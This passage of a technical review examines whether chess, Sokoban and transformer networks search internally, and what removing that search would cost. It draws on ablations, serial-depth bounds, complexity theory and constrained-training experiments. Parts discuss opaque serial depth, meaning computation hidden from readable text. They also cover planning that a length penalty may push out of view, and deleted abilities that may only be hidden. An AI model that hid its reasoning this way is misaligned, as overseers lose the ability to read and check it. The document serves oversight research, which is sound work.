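Ranking heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. A backup that does nothing in normal operation looks like a useless part until the main part fails, so a list of a network's planning parts made by studying it intact could miss the backups.

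Ahmad and colleagues dispute that spares wake up at all. In their account, later parts oppose the main signal all the time, and an ablation merely releases that opposition. Earlier work points partly in the same direction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair in the GPT-2 task to two heads that normally push against the right name. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later part's contribution to the verdict is close to a straight line in the dose,

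contribution = own + γλ

with a fixed slope γ for each part. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those pushed against the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between reasonably well. The evidence covers one true-or-false task and the GPT-2 circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, so nobody knows whether look-ahead in game-playing networks behaves like this.

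On either account, removing one part understates what that part contributes. Whether it also understates the capability loss depends on what takes over. If heuristics take over, the remaining performance is correctly left out of L, because a network without internal search could have the same heuristics. If a second copy of the look-ahead takes over, the ablation has missed part of its target, and the remaining performance should be counted in L.

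In Leela, the performance that remains probably comes partly from other look-ahead and partly from something else. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles in which patching confirmed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the fourteenth layer. Cutting the one attention weight removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them. Something else kept it there in the rest, and part of that is likely to be more look-ahead, because Cruz showed that other heads matter for other kinds of puzzle. In Sokoban, clearing 37 random path channels reduced performance by 41.3%, and clearing the other 22 as well added only 16.3 points to the loss. The network has several channels for each direction, and the remaining ones evidently make up for some of the loss.

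The parts that matter can also change with the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads of Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as an input. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for a fork moved an average of 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper, although the weights did not change. The heads that mattered for quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, so the shift does not show where planning happens. But a list of heads made at one setting could miss heads that matter at another.

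Removing more parts at once, as Gong and colleagues did, leaves less search behind, so L shrinks. But it also removes more functions unrelated to search and gives the remaining layers inputs less like those they were trained on, so F and H grow. For example, Leela's heads for the rook's moves help work out what a rook will attack after the follow-up move, and presumably what it attacks now. Removing them entirely would make the network worse at chess that needs no look-ahead.

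### Damage to a part and the loss of a function

Li and Janson keep the rest of the network fixed because they want to understand the network as it is. But a measurement of the capability lost without a part can let the rest of the network change. Training without the part could always arrive at the old weights, with the part held at its least harmful constant. If training works well, the resulting network should therefore do at least as well as the ablated one on the training objective. The least harmful ablation gives an upper bound on the capability lost, and a separate experiment that retrains the network after removing the part can show how much smaller the actual drop is.

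The ceiling does not apply to the performance lost by doing without internal search. If developers trained the Sokoban network from scratch with only the 37 other channels, it might learn to store routes in those channels and recover much of the lost solve rate by planning there.

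## What theory says about limits on depth

Probing and ablation examine one trained network at a time, whereas complexity theory, the study of how much time and hardware different problems require, sets limits on every network of a given design, whatever its weights. If such a limit made one forward pass too short for planning, a network running without external search would have no internal search to suppress, and forbidding internal search would not reduce its performance.

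### Steps that have to happen in sequence

A network does most of the arithmetic in a pass side by side. What limits a long chain of reasoning is the number of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by treating the network as a circuit, a set of simple operations connected by wires. Each operation, or gate, either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, for example) or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The serial depth of a network that computes a function f is

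depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f

where the number of gates may grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that restriction, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a fairly shallow circuit.

The worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time) and applies the function (one step), which makes four in total. The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. A different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps,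 but finding the shortest one is usually intractable.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Every pass of an ordinary language model ends in a readable token, so the chain covers a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion).

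These figures don't mean that Gemma can reason for thousands of steps. Most of the smallest model's 26 layers contribute 169 steps each, 124 of which come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. For example, a single weighted sum over the 1,152 numbers the model keeps for each token takes 12 steps.

### Designs that carry hidden values forward

The depth of a pass grows slowly with the length of the text. Doubling the length adds eight steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Other designs carry internal values from one token or one round of computation to the next without turning them into text, and their longest hidden chains can be far longer. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of each internal list of numbers and K the number of hidden reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

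| Design | Growth of the longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Transformer, with or without written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | L × K × (log T + log D) |

The bound on the smallest Gemma 3 model's opaque serial depth would stay at 4,490 if the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but would rise to about 4.5 million if it instead fed its last layer's values straight back into its first layer 1,000 times. A model that stores unreadable memories between conversations has no bound that depends only on its size and the length of its text. Models with this kind of feedback or memory could use hidden values alone to do search that an ordinary model would have to write out, so a ban on internal search might hurt their performance more.

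The bound also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, revises a whole block of tokens over up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors between rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. But when they restricted the vectors to information about a few likely tokens, the model did just as well on their benchmarks. If those tokens count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

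*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Tokens count as a readable break in the chain only if the model first learned them by imitating material people can understand, its vocabulary has not grown beyond that material, and developers have not repurposed the tokens to carry another kind of data. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, and ordinary later training doesn't change it, even if the written reasoning becomes illegible.

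Their gates are also more powerful, since each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. By this count, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same network. Depth figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing models measured in the same way. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

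Depth is a loose guide to what a model can work out without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. They think Astra may be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, yet its time horizon without written reasoning grew by considerably more than that. Depth can also rise without any planning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every layer repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, using no learned weights, which adds about 12,200 steps to one path through the model. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure of depth.

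### How hard planning is

The theoretical case that planning needs depth goes back to 1987, when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, chance helps determine the next state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. They proved that finding the best policy is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If circuits of reasonable size could solve one P-complete problem with a depth that grows roughly like the logarithm of the input's length, they could solve every polynomial-time problem that way, and most theorists believe they can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single pass.

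This inference is reasonable for a lot of planning, but it doesn't show that a forward pass is too short to contain any. The theorem describes how depth must grow as problems get larger, and gives no size at which a particular network fails. It also covers the hardest cases and requires the best possible policy, while a chess network only has to find good moves in positions that come up.

Chance also matters, because the same 1987 paper proves that parallel algorithms can solve the problem very fast when each action has only one possible outcome. Moves in chess and pushes in Sokoban are like this, but neither result applies to them directly, because the theorems assume that the input lists every state, and chess has too many positions to list. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) concludes that a network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban for levels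 of every size, although many other planning problems have simple policies that work for any number of objects. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied played on small grids, where this limit may not apply.

Choosing a good action can also be much easier than predicting its outcome. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a decision process in which the agent evaluates a logic circuit one gate at a time, and each attempt succeeds with probability two thirds. A circuit of constant depth can compute the best policy, but computing the exact expected reward of an action is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A network could therefore act optimally without the depth needed to compute the expected reward of its actions. In such a task, banning internal search could leave performance unchanged, even though planning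 is hard.

When the agent can't observe the full state, as in many card games, the limit from the 1987 result is stricter. Most likely, no efficient procedure can play optimally while the game is running, even after unlimited preparation. Training is a kind of preparation, so this limit applies to learned heuristics as much as to search, and it gives no reason to think that it affects one more than the other.

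### Search that needs width

Some searches need little depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points using 18 + 2 × log₂ n layers, with the logarithm rounded up. Their construction first records which points are directly connected. In each round, it considers every pair of points i and j and every possible halfway point k. If known paths lead from i to k and from k to j, then a path leads from i to j. The length of the paths it can detect doubles every round, so seven rounds, and 32 layers in total, are enough for 128 points.

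To be that fast, the construction needs n³ blank tokens to store the halfway points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. The result also concerns only what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. Still, it shows that a fixed number of layers can check a very large number of possible routes at once.

Game trees behave similarly. Suppose a player and an opponent alternate for four turns, with three options at each turn. There are 3⁴ = 81 end positions. Once each has a value, the player works backwards, taking the highest of three values on the player's own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Each choice takes two comparisons in sequence, because the second compares the result of the first with the remaining value. Four turns therefore take eight steps in sequence, although the full calculation involves 54 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 80 comparisons.

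Let E be the number of sequential steps needed to set up and evaluate one end position. The 81 evaluations can run at the same time, so the depth of the whole search is

E + 8

and the total work is 81 evaluations plus 80 comparisons. Looking further ahead, or considering more moves, multiplies the width and adds only a little to the depth.

| Options per turn | Turns | End positions | Comparisons in sequence |
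|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 16 |
| 30 | 4 | 810,000 | 20 |
| 30 | 8 | about 656 billion | 40 |

A chess position offers roughly thirty moves. A network that searched all of them in this way would run out of width long before it ran out of depth, so an internal search in a chess network would have to cover only a few promising moves.

Comparing two values is also easy for a network, because

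max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each comparison took a whole layer, combining the 81 values would use eight of the fifteen layers in the Leela network and leave seven for setting up and evaluating the positions. Whether seven layers could do that well for 81 positions at once is doubtful, but nothing in the depth of the network rules out a smaller version.

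A limit on depth does rule out a long tree search that decides where to look next based on what it has just found, unless the design loops its layers or carries hidden values forward. If Leela's search program ran its 400 rounds strictly one after another, the computation would pass through 400 × 15 = 6,000 layers in sequence, which no single pass through fifteen layers could reproduce step by step.

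### Depth that training leaves unused

A network may learn to do far less than its depth allows. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a central point. Given the end of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch without written reasoning. It gets no credit for a partial solution, and every branch looks the same from the centre.

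A small transformer trained from scratch learned to do this for branches of three points but not four. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved branches of five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. Some models trained on shorter branches could solve branches of up to eight, although models trained directly on lengths of six to eight did no better than guessing. Models trained to write out the steps solved branches of 20 points after only 20 training updates.

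Network depth did not limit the models. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The limit seems to come from what models learn when training rewards only the final answer. It may have changed since, because Astra, released after the study, follows chains of look-ups far better than earlier OpenAI models.

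The star graphs also show that a planning test can easily measure something other than search. Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it starts at the target and works backwards. Every point on a branch has only one predecessor, so a network working backwards never has to compare alternatives. By the definitions used here, this is look-ahead but not search, and a limit on depth would restrict both.

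### A depth limit is not a search limit

Suppose a developer tried to prevent a network from searching by limiting its depth. A limit of E + 7 would block the search over 81 positions with one particular evaluation method. But if E is several hundred, the network could use a slightly shallower evaluation, lose very little accuracy, and search anyway. Blocking a search that uses even the crudest evaluation would take a limit close to eight steps. Hardly any useful network would fit under that limit, since the toy network with two hidden layers has a bound of nine and one weighted sum in the smallest Gemma 3 model takes 12.

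A looser limit would leave shallow search in place and still remove computations that have nothing to do with search. Merrill and Sabharwal list several other problems that transformers of logarithmic depth probably can't solve in general, such as evaluating a logic circuit or deciding whether certain sets of logical rules are consistent. Evaluating a circuit means working through its gates in order, without choosing among options. Tracking objects through a long series of shuffles also takes depth, and in their experiments the number of layers needed rose by about five with each doubling of the sequence's length. Following longer chains of facts, as in the questions about Belgrade's airport, also takes more layers.

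The performance lost under a depth limit therefore differs from the capability cost in two ways. Leaving aside whatever the network regains by reusing its capacity,

loss under the limit = excluded search + other excluded serial computation

capability cost = excluded search + surviving search

where each term stands for the performance that the computation contributes. Suppose a limit lowers a score by 30 points, and the shallow search that survives is worth 15. If 8 of the lost points came from search and 22 from other serial computation, the capability cost is 23 points. If 25 came from search and 5 from other computation, it is 40. Both cases produce the same 30-point drop, and a bound on the network's depth would be the same in both.

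## Training networks under constraints meant to keep search out

A depth limit, or any other way of keeping search out, could still serve as a constraint if someone trained a network under it and showed that the network did not search. No published experiment seems to do this from the start of training and also compare the result with an unconstrained network, though several do part of it and a few come close.

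### Search supplied as fixed code

Leela's training unintentionally tested the proposal to supply search as code. A strong tree search ran in all of the training games, and the policy network still learned look-ahead. A fixed search program therefore does not by itself prevent the network trained with it from learning look-ahead.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the training rule rewarded Leela's network for anticipating the search. Suppose the search gives 70% of its visits to a sacrifice. A network that gives the sacrifice 5% incurs a penalty of −0.7 × log 0.05, or about 2.1, for that move, while a network that gives it 70% incurs about 0.25. The rule rewards this foresight even though the engine may hardly need it, since the search program would find the sacrifice anyway.

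Imitation may even make search easier to learn. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) treats AlphaGo Zero as a case of internalisation, in which a network learns to produce directly what a slower procedure works out in steps. In its experiments on simple counting tasks, transformers struggled to learn from answers alone but learned easily from written steps. Internalising the steps worked only for some tasks and training methods, but it made some otherwise hard tasks learnable. A search program that supplies the training targets could therefore ease the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised.

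A developer could supply an optimiser in other ways. One is to score only the move that the whole system plays, so that the network gains little by finding what the external search would find anyway. Another is to build a solver into the network as a layer and let training adjust the problem that the solver receives. Training the network only to evaluate positions is less promising, because forecasting the result well means not overlooking forced mates, and this rewards look-ahead too. Nobody seems to have looked for learned search inside a network trained in any of these ways.

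Nobody has compared Leela with a network of the same design trained without tree search. The Sokoban agent learned to plan with no search program, so a network can learn to plan with or without tree search. But these two examples can't show whether training with tree search strengthened or weakened the look-ahead in Leela's network.

### Recurrent and feedforward Sokoban players

A developer could also choose a design that makes planning hard to learn. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) call the Sokoban agent's design DRC(3,3) because it has three layers and runs three rounds of computation per move. They compared it with feedforward networks, which keep no memory between moves, and with networks whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm. All the networks learned by trial and error on levels with four boxes.

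| Network | Design | Parameters | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with memory laid out like the board | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Feedforward | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Feedforward | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates moves with a learned model of the game | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, with memory as a flat list | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
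| ATreeC | Shaped like a search tree | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Mirrors a standard planning method, value iteration | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The DRC solved seven percentage points more levels than the CNN, with almost the same number of parameters. This gap doesn't necessarily measure how much performance a network loses when it can't plan, because the CNN may still plan without recurrence. Guez and colleagues note that a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single move, and Bush and colleagues later found signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban agent. Recurrence also gives a network memory and lets it reuse the same weights, which can help with more than planning.

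Apart from the flat-memory LSTM, the networks with a built-in planning structure did worst. This suggests that building in a planner can hurt performance. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because VIN had about a thirtieth of the DRC's parameters, and I2A solved 90% of levels in its original study, which used a different training set-up. Nobody checked whether these networks also learned a planner in their ordinary layers.

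Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and one of their tests gave networks extra thinking time. DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels when given up to ten idle steps at the start, while the flat-memory LSTM did not improve. Bush and colleagues confirmed the gain, and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports it even in DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move. Without extra steps, this small network often walks in circles at the start of a level, where extra computation is most useful. Extra thinking steps removed 60% of these cycles. Making the recurrent part much smaller therefore did not remove the planning.

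If a network performs better when given extra time, that is evidence that it plans. The lack of an improvement is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the network may finish its planning within the normal number of steps.

The best candidate for a player without search is a DRC(1,1) whose memory Guez and colleagues wiped before every move. They used it in an appendix to sort levels by difficulty. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels, four percentage points fewer than the full DRC(3,3). Unlike the network whose path channels Taufeeque and colleagues cleared, it trained under this constraint from the beginning and could adapt to it.

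If the memoryless network contains no search, four points is an estimate of how much capability is lost without search on ordinary Sokoban levels. That is a big assumption. One pass through one recurrent layer leaves the network little room to extend a route square by square, but its final layers have access to the whole board at once, and nobody has looked inside it. The constraint also removed more than planning, since the network could not store which box it was pushing. It had about 300,000 fewer parameters and did roughly a third of the computation.

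For the same network, the estimate also depends on the choice of levels. Guez and colleagues built their medium set from new levels that the memoryless network had failed to solve in ten attempts, so it solves almost none of them. A DRC(3,3) trained on medium levels solved 91.5%, and a deeper DRC(9,1) solved 94%. The memoryless network's shortfall is four points on ordinary levels and around ninety on medium ones. The gap is larger on medium levels because they are the small share of ordinary levels that a network without memory fails to solve.

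This also affects the path-channel ablation by Taufeeque and colleagues, who used medium-difficulty levels. Those levels seem likely to have come from the same set. If so, they are the ones on which a network needs its memory most, and the ablation would probably do much less damage on ordinary levels.

A constraint may also hurt performance only on unfamiliar problems. Guez and colleagues trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) scored 6.5 points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) scored 33.5 points lower. Both networks seem to plan, so the differences between them do not show the effect of lacking search. But a constrained network that matches an unconstrained one on familiar levels could still fall well behind on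 harder ones.

### Transformers that learn to search a graph

Training data can also act as a constraint. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal, given a list of one-way connections between points. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by its look-ahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

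The networks had six layers, and each trained on 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 points. One network trained on random graphs, which rarely require more than one or two steps of look-ahead. It scored poorly on longer problems, including some with a look-ahead of five, which occurred in its training data. Another trained on graphs balanced so that shortcuts did not work and every look-ahead appeared equally often, and it was nearly perfect on every test. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

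The researchers then reconstructed the successful network's computation by altering its attention weights one by one to find the ones that mattered, and changing parts of the input to learn what information each of them depended on. For every point in the graph, the network stores the set of points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets, much as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. When the sets are large enough, the network can identify which next step leads to the goal. Because it explores all the branches in parallel and picks one by where it leads, this is a much clearer case of internal search than anything in Leela. The method found the algorithm in trained networks but not in an untrained one.

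This study comes close to a clean comparison. The researchers trained two networks of the same size on the same number of examples, only one of which learned to search reliably, and applied their internal check to both. However, the random graphs removed both the incentive to search and practice with long problems, so the weaker network's failures could have either cause. The check also tests for only one algorithm. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* acknowledges that a network may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time, and the weaker network may well have learned a short-range version of the search.

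Even with balanced data, networks often failed to learn to search large graphs. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not reliably need less training. Networks that wrote out their exploration learned the task more easily, but they still struggled as the graphs grew.

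If training doesn't produce a search algorithm, forbidding search doesn't reduce performance, because the unconstrained network doesn't search either. That result could change with a different training method. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training can produce depth-first search, in which a network follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. The proof assumes a fixed first layer and a very regular set of training problems, so it doesn't show what ordinary training will produce.

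The same paper proves that a one-layer transformer needs a size of at least order N² to do this search on densely connected graphs with N points, while a two-layer transformer needs only about N log N. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, these sizes are one million and about ten thousand. A one-layer limit would therefore increase the size needed for the search without ruling it out, so a developer would also have to limit the network's width.

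### Penalties on computation and length

Hubinger and colleagues suggested a penalty on running time in 2019, but it remains largely untested as a way of removing search. This may be partly because the penalty has no effect unless the network can stop early or choose how many rounds to run. They also argued that penalties on description length would encourage learned search. Similar penalties are common, such as the term in AlphaGo Zero's training rule that keeps weights small.

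*Learning When to Plan* (2025) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning and subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for every token of written planning. A 200-token plan would lower the reward by 0.2 or 1.0. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores barely changed, whereas written planning consistently improved performance in the paper's main experiments.

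The paper suggests that the agents may have internalised their planning as they became proficient. If so, the penalty moved the planning inside the agents, where people can no longer read it, and the unchanged score does not measure the value of planning itself. The agents may instead have learned which actions usually work in that environment and stopped needing to plan. The scores fit both explanations, so an experimenter would have to look inside the agents to tell them apart.

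### Training each position only for its own token

Another experiment comes closer to measuring a cost. When a language model processes a word, it stores internal values that it will read again at later positions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that these values have two jobs, since they help predict the next token and they also supply information for every later one. Training improves both at once. The training signal is the sum

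Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

where θ_i stands for the model's weights as it uses them at position i, and ℓ_j is its error in predicting the token that follows position j. The terms with j equal to i improve the present prediction. Those with j greater than i teach the model to prepare for later ones.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) removed the gradient terms with j greater than i, which adjust the computation at token i to reduce the loss at a later token j. They call this myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier internal values, but it is never trained to make them useful later. Any benefit to later tokens comes from what they call breadcrumbs, values that help with the present token and turn out to help later as well. They call computing values specifically for later tokens pre-caching.

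They first built a task that rewards preparation. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers and sometimes has to output the sum

sin(10 x₁) + sin(10 x₂) + … + sin(10 x₁₀)

of the ten numbers before the current one. The easy way is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later. Ordinary training found this method and reduced the error to between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the model had to output the sum. With myopic training the error stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, where a model that always answers zero scores 1.26. On this task, the ban on preparation destroyed nearly all of the performance.

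Myopic training did little harm on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch and got an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 27 equally likely tokens and choosing among 30. A model that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context.

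The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started from finished models and continued training them myopically, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation for later tokens learned in the original training, which would make the measured gap too small. The passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect planning over a page.

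This is a real difference between two networks trained with the same resources, one of them under a constraint. But a myopic model can still search under that constraint, by comparing several candidates for the next token within a single pass. The constraint would change nothing in a chess network that outputs one move per pass. Myopic training also discourages all preparation for later tokens, including storing the result of a sum, which involves no comparison of alternatives. A myopic model writing a rhyming couplet would have little reason to choose the rhyme at the line break, though it could still search for one when it reached the last word. Wu and colleagues looked for sines computed in advance in the artificial task, but did not look for plans or search in the language models.

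### Confining an ability and deleting it

In principle, a developer could let a network learn to search in one part of its weights and then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method for the first step. During training, each example produces gradients, which are used to update the weights. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that examples of a chosen kind update only a chosen region of the network. The mask usually consists of ones, which let gradients pass, and zeros, which block them.

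The method requires a developer to decide which examples belong in which region. That is feasible for a subject such as virology, because documents can be sorted by topic, but there is no such label for search. Finding a winning sacrifice in a chess position takes look-ahead, but also ordinary knowledge of how to attack a king. If all such positions went to one region, that region would learn both, and deleting it would remove both. Meanwhile, the rest of the network could learn to search from the positions the developer had judged harmless.

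Trying to delete an ability may also only hide it. The usual test is to train the edited network briefly on related material and see how fast the ability returns. If it returns much faster than a network without the ability could learn it from scratch, the edited network still held most of what it needed.

This test is harder to interpret for search than for facts. A deleted fact stays gone until it appears in the training data again, but a network can relearn search from the objective alone, much as the Sokoban agent learned to plan. If a developer deletes the search and then retrains the network on the ordinary objective to recover other functions lost in the deletion, the retraining favors search just as the original training did. The retrained network's score could then include search that has grown back. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with planning in any network.

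A related method changes the mix of training data to influence which algorithm the network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this on classifying strings of brackets, a task where two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. The network could check that the brackets were properly nested, or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The string ")(" passes only the second check. They calculated how each training example would affect the two solutions, then gave more or less weight to the examples that separated them most. This changed the share of trained networks that used each algorithm.

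Choosing between counting and nesting resembles choosing between a heuristic and a search that give the same answers. The theory behind the method shows where the resemblance ends. It compares two solutions A and B by the quantity

ΔL · n + Δλ · log n

where n is the number of training examples, ΔL is how much larger B's error is than A's, and Δλ is how much more complex B is. A positive total favours A. Let A be a heuristic and B a search. If both fit the data equally well, ΔL is zero and the simpler one wins. Now suppose the search is more complex by 10 units but has an error smaller by 0.001. With a million examples, complexity contributes about +138 in favour of the heuristic and the error contributes −1,000, so the search wins easily. Adding pressure for simplicity can keep search out only where search brings almost no benefit, and there the cost is close to zero anyway. A developer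 could instead remove the examples on which search does better, but this takes useful training away from the heuristics too.

### Suppressing the ability to copy from context

The closest parallel to a clean experiment concerns induction heads, a simpler mechanism than search. If a text mentions Marie Curie and the word "Marie" comes up again, these attention heads find what followed the first "Marie" and help the language model predict "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they play a major role in in-context learning, the much wider ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

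Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model could develop in-context learning with much less copying. Their training method, HAPAX, ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the text, because the model could have predicted that token by copying. These tokens stay in the model's input. Ignoring the errors on them removed 31.7% of the training signal for a model with one billion parameters.

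Şahin and colleagues also trained an ordinary model as a baseline and a third model as a control. For the control, they ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random. After 5,000 training steps, they tested all three on strings of random tokens repeated twice, which a model can complete only by copying.

| After 5,000 steps | Ordinary training | Random tokens ignored | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
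| Accuracy at repeating random strings | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
| Average error on ordinary text | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |

The random control separates the effect of losing copying from the effect of training on less signal. Removing a random third of the training signal raised the error by 0.03, while removing the third that rewards copying raised it by 1.09. However, the control ran for only 5,000 of the full 19,900 steps, and the main results come from a single training run for each method.

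By the end of training, the HAPAX model did almost as well as the ordinary model on tasks whose answer the model has to produce itself, such as naming a country's capital after five examples of other countries. Averaged over 34 such tasks, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying. Suppressing the mechanism therefore greatly reduces performance on text in general, but on these tasks it reduces performance only slightly or improves it.

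A stricter version also ignored tokens that nearly repeated an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a space in front. It discarded 52.5% of the training signal and reduced copying further. It did worse than plain HAPAX on the standard version of the 34 tasks, beating the ordinary model on 7 of the 24 tasks with a clear difference, compared with 13 of 22 for plain HAPAX. The tighter constraint reduced copying more but also weakened other abilities more, much as ablating more heads does.

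Şahin and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% at matching earlier text at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads that matched earlier text best, six worked against predicting the token they had found. The Sokoban comparisons and the myopic training experiments lack this kind of internal check.

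Even so, HAPAX weakened the mechanism without eliminating it. To find out why, Şahin and colleagues took internal values from an early layer of a partly trained model and inserted them into a network with random weights. These values record which token came before each token in the text. The highest matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some tendency to match earlier text seems to exist before training, and a model has other reasons to record the previous token.

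Copying is unusually easy to target, because a short rule finds every token that copying helps predict and one score detects the attention heads that copy. Search has no such rule or score. The closest thing to such a rule is the puzzle filter that Jenner and colleagues used, but it also selects positions that are hard for other reasons. Even with both tools, the copying experiment left one strong matching head in place.

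## Experiments that could estimate the cost

The copying experiment by Şahin and colleagues is a good template for an estimate. Researchers don't have a simple score for detecting search, as they do for copying, but they can read plans almost directly in a few small networks. A similar experiment could start with those networks.

### Networks with readable plans

Sokoban is the best place to begin because the DRC(3,3), a network with three layers and three rounds of computation per move, is small and has path channels that show its planned routes. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one such network by hand, then used a simple automatic labelling method on four others trained from different random starts and found the same kinds of channels. An experimenter could therefore look for plans in many new networks without inspecting every channel.

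The standard sets of harder levels would bias the result. The medium set favours networks with memory, because it contains only levels that a memoryless network failed. Guez and colleagues built the hard set from levels that a partly trained DRC(3,3) failed ten times. Testing on the hard set would probably make the cost look too small, because it leaves out the levels on which the unconstrained design does well. An experimenter should generate fresh levels and sort them by a measure that does not depend on any network, such as the length of the shortest solution. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* computed shortest solutions for the existing levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, which took a few seconds to 15 minutes per level.

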